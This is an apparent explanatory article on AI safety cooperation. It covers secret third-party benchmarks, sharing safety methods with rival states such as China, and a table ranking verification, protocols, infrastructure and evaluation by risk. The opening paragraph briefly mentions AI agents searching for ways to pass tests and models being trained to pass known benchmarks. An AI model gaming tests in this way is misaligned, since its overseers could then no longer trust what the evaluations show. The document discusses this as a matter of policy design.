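A public institute could take on a more limited job that needs fewer chips, writing the tests and keeping some of them secret while the companies' agents search for ways to pass. Anthropic's study used a hidden benchmark in this way, but Anthropic's own researchers chose it. A company would find it harder to train a model for a test that an outsider wrote and kept secret. People would still have to decide what to test for, and Chen and colleagues' results give no evidence that agents can take over that judgment.

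### Sharing safety work with a rival

Safety methods that need little expertise to use would also be easier to share. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the design was simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. A few thousand training examples that made a model less deceptive might be as easy to share with China, though they could also make Chinese models more attractive to customers.

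Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in working with a rival on AI safety. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They then compare four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main difficulty | Suitability for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
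| Verification | Checking how much compute a training run used | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance, and inspectors could learn about secret hardware | Better |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries may push for standards that favour their own companies | Better |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | The same tools can make AI more capable | Worse |
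| Evaluation | Joint tests of a model's abilities | Testers may reveal ways of getting more out of a model, or knowledge about weapons | Worse |

Verification is a promising area for cooperation because a method can confirm a claim without revealing much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved cameras of limited resolution. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws, so that neither side could easily plant one. Cooperating on protocols is even easier when they contain only what both sides already know.

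The ranking is a judgment about risk and does not measure benefits. Shared protocols may be safe partly because they contain so little. The ranking is also not an argument against cooperation on infrastructure or evaluation, some of which is harmless. For example, testing a model for biased answers reveals far less than testing whether it can design a pathogen.

Anthropic's published research software illustrates the concern about infrastructure. It has agents keep trying training methods until scores on a set of safety benchmarks improve. A developer could replace those benchmarks with tests of programming skill and use much of the same code to make a model more capable.

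Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American papers in the field have no foreign author. Official joint testing has mostly involved friendly countries. British and American officials tested OpenAI's o1 together in 2024. An international network of safety institutes, which does not include China, has since run joint tests in several languages and on AI agents.

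The United States and China have chosen one of the easier subjects, protocols, and one of the harder ones, evaluation. Their planned incident channel needs a common definition of an incident, and Scott Bessent expected them to compare how they test models before release. They could start with tests for false or biased answers and keep their tests for hacking and weapons private, but those two dangers concern both governments most.
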